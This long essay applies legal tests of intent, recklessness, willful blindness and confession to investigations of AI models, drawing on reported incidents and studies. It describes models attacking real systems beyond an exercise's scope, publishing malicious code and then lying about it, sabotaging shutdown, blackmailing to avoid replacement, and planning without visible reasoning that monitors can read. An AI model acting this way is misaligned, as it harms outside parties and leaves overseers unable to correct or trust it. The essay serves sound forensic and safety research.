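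Investigators don't have a list of points for a real system, so Ward and colleagues offer a second, behavioral test, in which the investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to an AI agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course. On an ordinary level, both agents would have collected the coin, and an observer could not have told their goals apart.

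### What the definition leaves out

These definitions cover purpose but not oblique intention. Under them, the robot that clipped the open gate did not intend to break it, even if it had predicted that a collision was virtually certain. Ashton therefore adds a definition under which a system obliquely intends a side effect if it predicts that the effect is almost certain, given either its action or the success of its plan. This definition and the Law Commission's draft give the same answer in the case of the aircraft bomber with the unreliable timer.

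Ashton's definition of direct intention is less convincing. It includes any foreseeable result that the system could have made less likely by acting differently. Ashton reasons that courts infer aims from choices in much the same way. That inference works for a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head, because he has no other likely aim. But people who drive to the shops can foresee a crash and could have made one less likely by staying at home, and very few of them aim to crash.

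None of the definitions requires the system to understand that its actions are wrong. Ashton leaves this out because ignorance of the law is generally no excuse for people. But the law can expect an adult to know that breaking other people's gates is wrong, and it has no basis for expecting the same of a robot. Ashton also mentions New Caledonian crows, which bend wire into hooks to reach food. A crow might satisfy the definition when it steals a ring, but nobody would call it guilty. Even a thermostat passes the behavioral test, because it leaves the heating off if the room is certain to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits best when a system behaves like a rational agent. Intent in this sense can help predict what a system will do next, but it does not by itself justify blame.

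### Does a language model have one set of goals?

The formal definition assumes that a system has a single measure of how well things turn out, which a language model may not have. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit when the user asked what to have for breakfast. It also hinted when the user suggested an apple, but not when the user had already suggested a banana. GPT-4 would have pursued something else with different instructions, so a critic can fairly conclude that nobody can say what such a model wants in general, only what it pursues under particular instructions.

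Intent that lasts only as long as a model's instructions may be enough for some purposes. A criminal court asks only what a defendant intended at the time of the act, and an employee may pursue an employer's goals at work and drop them at home. But if a model's goals change with its instructions, what it intended in one conversation is weak evidence of what it will intend in the next, so propensity reasoning would be even less reliable for a model than for a person.

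The behavioral test can also fail when a system's goals change. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they repeated the request but named the explosive and said the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped helping once the user was certain to have the knowledge anyway.

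Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until someone named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make one. Or it may have recognized their purpose from the start, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they think, the teaching may have been intentional. The two replies cannot show which explanation is right, because the added sentence changed both what the user supposedly knew and how plainly the request mentioned an explosive. A better experiment would name the explosive in both requests and change only what the user already knows.

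## Which of these methods work on AI systems, and which fail?

Investigators have begun to run such experiments on AI models involved in real incidents. The most detailed example is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examines four incidents where the company's Claude models got into outside organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A court would want to know whether the models realized they had left the exercise.

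### What Claude Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic based this on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In September it withdrew that interpretation and admitted it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

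In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

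The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies a question that nobody asked the original. The original ignored the matter in 27% of cases, but it called the evidence simulated in 72%, so the cases where it said nothing about the matter explain little of the gap.

A better defense is that context matters. Someone who has been told that everything is simulated should expect a good simulation to look real. Suppose the model started with odds of 1 to 99 that a system was real, and that a genuine-looking security certificate was three times as likely to come from a real system (both numbers are invented). One certificate would raise the probability to only about 3%. Five independent clues of the same strength would raise the odds to

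$$\frac{1}{99}\times 3^5\approx 2.5$$

or a probability of about 71%, and the model saw far more than five. It could resist them all only by supposing a simulation so elaborate that everything in it looked real. Mythos 5 took roughly this view. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic then used resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point. The researchers chose the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software and edited the evidence that came before it. The table shows the results.

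| Evidence added | Reasoning said the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |

Stronger cues changed what the model said much more than what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from carrying out its original plan. It did so in every rerun, and in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated place to publish the software instead.

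This last result rules out complete indifference, because a model that behaved the same whether or not the situation was real would have carried on. Mythos 5 behaved more like a driver who speeds through a crowd unless he is certain of hitting someone. The closest human category is recklessness, provided the model was aware of the risk at the time.

Editing the evidence gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model openly called the company's website real. When researchers added a record showing that the business was years old, the model still engaged with the site in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it. A banner denying permission cut that to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was only reading pages or data. A direct note forbidding access cut it to zero.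 Opus 4.7 seems to have thought it had permission. Its mistake resembles that of Morissette, the scrap dealer who thought the Air Force had abandoned its bomb casings, though Morissette had better grounds for his belief.

#### A second incident

Mythos 5 also acted against real people during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 indications that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every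 rerun, even though it usually said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 reruns.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single plain sentence was enough, but the sentence's position may explain the difference. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of Anthropic's reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. An investigator who tested only one position could conclude that the model obeys instructions or that it ignores them, depending on the position.

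Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developer and the body that ran the second set of tests. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and is reviewing AISI's. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published findings on either. Its most recent report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

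### Was Mythos 5 willfully blind?

*Global-Tech* requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and act deliberately to avoid learning it. A prosecutor would start early in the incident, when Mythos 5 noted that something "smells like the REAL internet", reasoned that publishing the software there would not be okay, and then declared itself fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It never systematically tested that conclusion in more than 1,800 actions. Five times, it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way.

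Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favored simulation. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Honest confusion should produce some mistakes in the other direction, and the researchers think this pattern points to motivated reasoning.

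The defense has a good answer on each requirement. When asked, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when questioned further, and neither is high. The 79% figure reflects what copies concluded when they saw the evidence piece by piece, not what the model believed while it was acting. Mythos 5 also carried on without running a test, but that is not a deliberate action to avoid the truth, as it was when Pentalpha hid a fact from its own lawyer.

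The defense should win under *Global-Tech*, mainly on the second requirement. The Canadian decision in *Sansregret* fits the facts better, because the court accepted that the man believed the woman consented but convicted him for how he had kept that belief. The comparison is still strained, because a courier avoids looking in the trunk for fear of prison, while nobody has shown that a model gains anything by not knowing except being able to continue its task.

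The doctrine does suggest a useful experiment, offering the model an easy way to find out and seeing whether it declines. But investigating does not guarantee good faith, in a model or a courier. Another Anthropic model, an unreleased one used for research, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, then attacked its neighbors on the network. It read 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a copy that saw the same items out of context read 66% that way.

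### Asking a fresh copy what it would foresee

The weak step in *DPP v Smith* was assuming that Smith foresaw whatever an ordinary person would have foreseen, since he may have been less perceptive. An investigator of an AI system can instead ask a copy of that system what it would foresee, because the copy has exactly the same abilities.

But a copy without the history of the incident can show only what the model was capable of recognizing. Inferring from this that the model did recognize it would repeat the mistake in *Smith*. A model in the middle of a long task may overlook something it would notice at once in a short question, just as a frightened driver may overlook something they would notice when calm.

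A closer test is to stop the incident partway through and question the model. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 record. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, almost none did, although the evidence that it was on the real internet had grown. Whether it foresaw harm would therefore depend on which act the charge concerned. Asking also affects the result, because the question can prompt a thought that wasn't there before, just as asking a driver whether anyone might get hurt makes him think about it.

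We usually assume that a person who gives the right answer when asked also has it in mind when acting, but this assumption is doubtful for models. In one experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned such harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack. One possible explanation is that safety training shaped how these models answer questions more than how they behave during a long, difficult task. If so, a correct answer is good evidence of what a model can foresee, but poor evidence that this foresight influenced what it did.

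### Counting reruns

The doctrine of chances depends on estimates of how often misfortunes happen to innocent people, and in cases like Sally Clark's those estimates were badly wrong. With an AI model, investigators can rerun the same situation many times and measure how often a behavior occurs. The research model in Anthropic's third incident eventually recognized that its target was a real company and stopped attacking it, which looks like evidence of good intentions. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never did when the real name was replaced by a fictional one. The original model had responded to the right evidence, but it had been unlikely to do so.

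Repeated runs of one model are not independent evidence. Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its target in four separate runs. It would be striking if four different people each made that mistake, but the four runs share a cause, so the later ones add little to the first.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If an investigator takes $n$ reruns from one point in a record, and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the reruns are worth roughly

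$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With $\rho=0.5$, a hundred reruns from one point are worth about two. Twenty reruns from each of five unrelated points, also a hundred in all, are worth between nine and ten. Anthropic made the same point about one of its own comparisons, where extra samples from the same actions would barely have improved the precision.

Independence also affects predictions. Suppose the research model has a 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions. If the stretches are independent, the chance that it stops somewhere in 300 actions is

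$$1-0.945^{30}\approx 0.82$$

If a run that does not stop early is of the kind that never stops, the chance stays at 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

Even an accurate rate of harmful behavior applies only to the situation in which it was measured. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, in 31%. In AISI's hundred scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Opus 5 in 1%. The two tests counted different acts, and Anthropic's used an automated examiner that tried to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 did much worse in both tests, and that ranking is probably reliable, but neither test measured how often Opus 5 would do harm in ordinary use.

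### Cover-ups

In the AISI incident, another user flagged Mythos 5's contribution as malicious, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model denied wrongdoing and publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, while replacing the malicious code with a new version of it.

The lie hardly helps to show whether the model knew the developers were real, though it would be damning in a human intruder. Lying was part of the attack, and a model that took the developers for characters in an exercise would have lied just as readily. Similarly, the burned body in *Calnen* was good evidence of an unlawful killing but much weaker evidence that the killing was murder rather than manslaughter.

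Hiding things from its own supervisors would be stronger evidence that a model thought it was breaking their rules. Anthropic found no attempt at this in its four incidents, but it is unclear how much that absence proves.

That problem arose in *Model Incrimination*, a study in model forensics, the investigation of why an AI model took a harmful or suspicious action. One of the models studied, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took shortcuts in its tasks. If Kimi had believed that the user would object, there should have been some trace of that belief, such as an effort to cover up the shortcuts. The study used the absence of such evidence to argue that Kimi did not hold this belief, but confounds limited confidence in the conclusion.

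The absence of a cover-up is hard to use as evidence of innocence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that knows it is disobeying conceals the fact in 30 of 100 runs, and one that thinks its shortcut is acceptable leaves out the same detail in 2 of 100. Finding concealment would favor guilty knowledge by 15 to 1, while finding none would favor innocence by only 98 to 70, or 1.4 to 1. Investigators also don't know how often a model that knows it is disobeying would really conceal it. Such a model may still report what it did, because training rewarded candid reports or because it never considered that anyone might check. To measure the real rate, investigators would need models whose guilty knowledge they had already established by other means.

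### Confessions

The wording of a question can sway a model's answer at least as easily as a human suspect's. Anthropic found that a model often gave a different account when asked a general question, such as "What's going on?", than when asked directly whether it was connected to the real internet. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorized to access the real company's system. When researchers then asked who exactly had authorized it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it was not authorized.

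The concession was correct, but the experiment on students accused of cheating gives reason to worry about the method. The research model likewise admitted at least some bias in 100% of its answers after researchers accused it in detail. Those figures don't show how often models admit to a fault in sound reasoning when asked the same question. AI researchers, unlike the police, could measure that rate before relying on any confession.

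Mythos 5 was less easily swayed. When it admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. That is plausible, but the model was also trained on many stories in which private notes contain guilty secrets, and the word "private" may have prompted it to write one.

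Researchers have trained some models not to confess. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not admit when asked directly. Because the researchers know each model's hidden behavior, they can measure which methods of investigation uncover it, which is not possible with human suspects. In this setting, a denial is almost no evidence of innocence, because training has made guilty models as likely as innocent ones to deny a hidden behavior.

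In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the answer. This is roughly equivalent to a prosecutor's grant of immunity, and it removes a common motive for lying. Across their tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

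The figure is encouraging, but it also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it did so in 10% of cases, staying silent about a violation in 4.4% of cases would mean that it left nearly half of its violations unreported. A model also can't confess to something it hasn't noticed. One that had convinced itself that its victims were simulated would sincerely report that it had done nothing wrong, so this training is likely to help least in a case like that of Mythos 5.

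### Motive without human drives

Jurors can weigh a motive because they know roughly what people want, but that knowledge can mislead when applied to AI models. At one point in the incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency, which would suggest greed in a human intruder. The record shows that it needed to pay for a phone number in order to register an email address, which it needed to publish the software and complete the exercise.

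A list of the usual motives for attacking a company would probably not have helped a detective explain an incident at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR concluded that they were trying to find out how a test was scored.

Human motives can still be useful hypotheses, since models learn from human writing and may imitate it, but each hypothesis needs a test. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5, a later model from the same company, a fundraising email to improve. The accompanying documents included a legal review showing that the firm's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs, and cited legal, financial and ethical reasons together. Removing the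 ethical content cut disclosure to 35%, about three times the effect of removing any other single factor, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

The ethical motive was real but explained only part of Kimi's behavior. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email was going to the firm's board, 23% when it was going to a regulator and 11% when it was going to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake mattered, because a purely ethical whistleblower would have told all three at similar rates. An investigator studying a human employee would have had to rely on general experience to choose between the stated reasons.

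The closest thing a model has to a background motive is its training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had sometimes justified reckless or dishonest acts in training on the grounds that the websites were simulated, which was true. Such episodes made up only about 0.025% of the total. The company had also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It later trained another version from the same midpoint with more of these exercises. On a 10-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1. Courts can't test in this way whether a different upbringing would have changed a human defendant's behavior. Even so, Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

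### Alarming behavior with a less alarming explanation

Several reported cases of apparent scheming have turned out to have more ordinary causes, at least in part. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told models that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem in a series. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same behavior in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the instructions stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both stopped resisting.

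A model that valued its own survival should have resisted the clearer instruction too, so this is good evidence against self-preservation in those tests. But Palisade later reported that some models interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to, though the rate varied greatly with the wording of the instruction.

Blackmail is harder to explain innocently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The innocent explanation is that the model was completing a story. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that placing the important facts side by side may have made blackmail look like the expected next step.

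One result counts against that explanation. In a version where the model first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. A model that was only playing a part should have blackmailed at least as often when it recognized that the situation was fictional. But the researchers grouped these runs by what the model said rather than assigning them at random, and the Mythos 5 case shows that such statements can be only loosely related to behavior. Changing the evidence that the situation was real would be a better experiment.

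Other cases had causes that experience with human suspects would not suggest. Aditya and Gerson traced a deception by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had written into its record. *Model Incrimination* attributes Kimi's shortcuts to a tendency toward less effort. These explanations help in deciding what to fix, but they don't make the behavior safe, because a monitoring system stops working even if the model disabled it out of confusion.

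### The investigator's advantages, and how long they may last

An investigator of an AI system can replay a situation, edit the evidence in it, read the model's reasoning and measure its internal activity, none of which a detective can do with a suspect. Replaying and editing have proved the most informative because they show what the behavior depends on without relying on the model's account of itself. Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Given the evidence in its own July report, that ranking seems to put too much trust in what the model says.

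Reading a model's reasoning can even make an investigator worse at detecting misconduct. An automated monitor that Anthropic ran over the Mythos 5 record flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only what had happened, it flagged about 50%. The model's assurances that everything was simulated had made the monitor less likely to flag its actions, much as confessions sway jurors who know the police extracted them. In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor flagged the harm only when the model's reasoning mentioned it.

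Internal measurements are at an early stage. One of Anthropic's tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of them (19%), the translation indicated that something was real. The model may have had doubts that it never wrote down. But the translations sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weakly suggestive.

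The written record can also be false. According to noze, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed. A replay that starts from a spoofed transcript reconstructs an event that never happened.

Models are also learning to do without written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.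 Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

This means that the absence of a written plan will be weaker evidence that a model had no plan. The absence is good evidence if the model needs to write out a plan in order to follow it, but a model that can work out 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing down its reasoning can probably also plan a simple deception that way.

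Replay and edited evidence depend less on written reasoning, but the model may realize it is in an experiment. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that internal measurements linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of Anthropic's audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the models' behavior. In AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized simulations too often.
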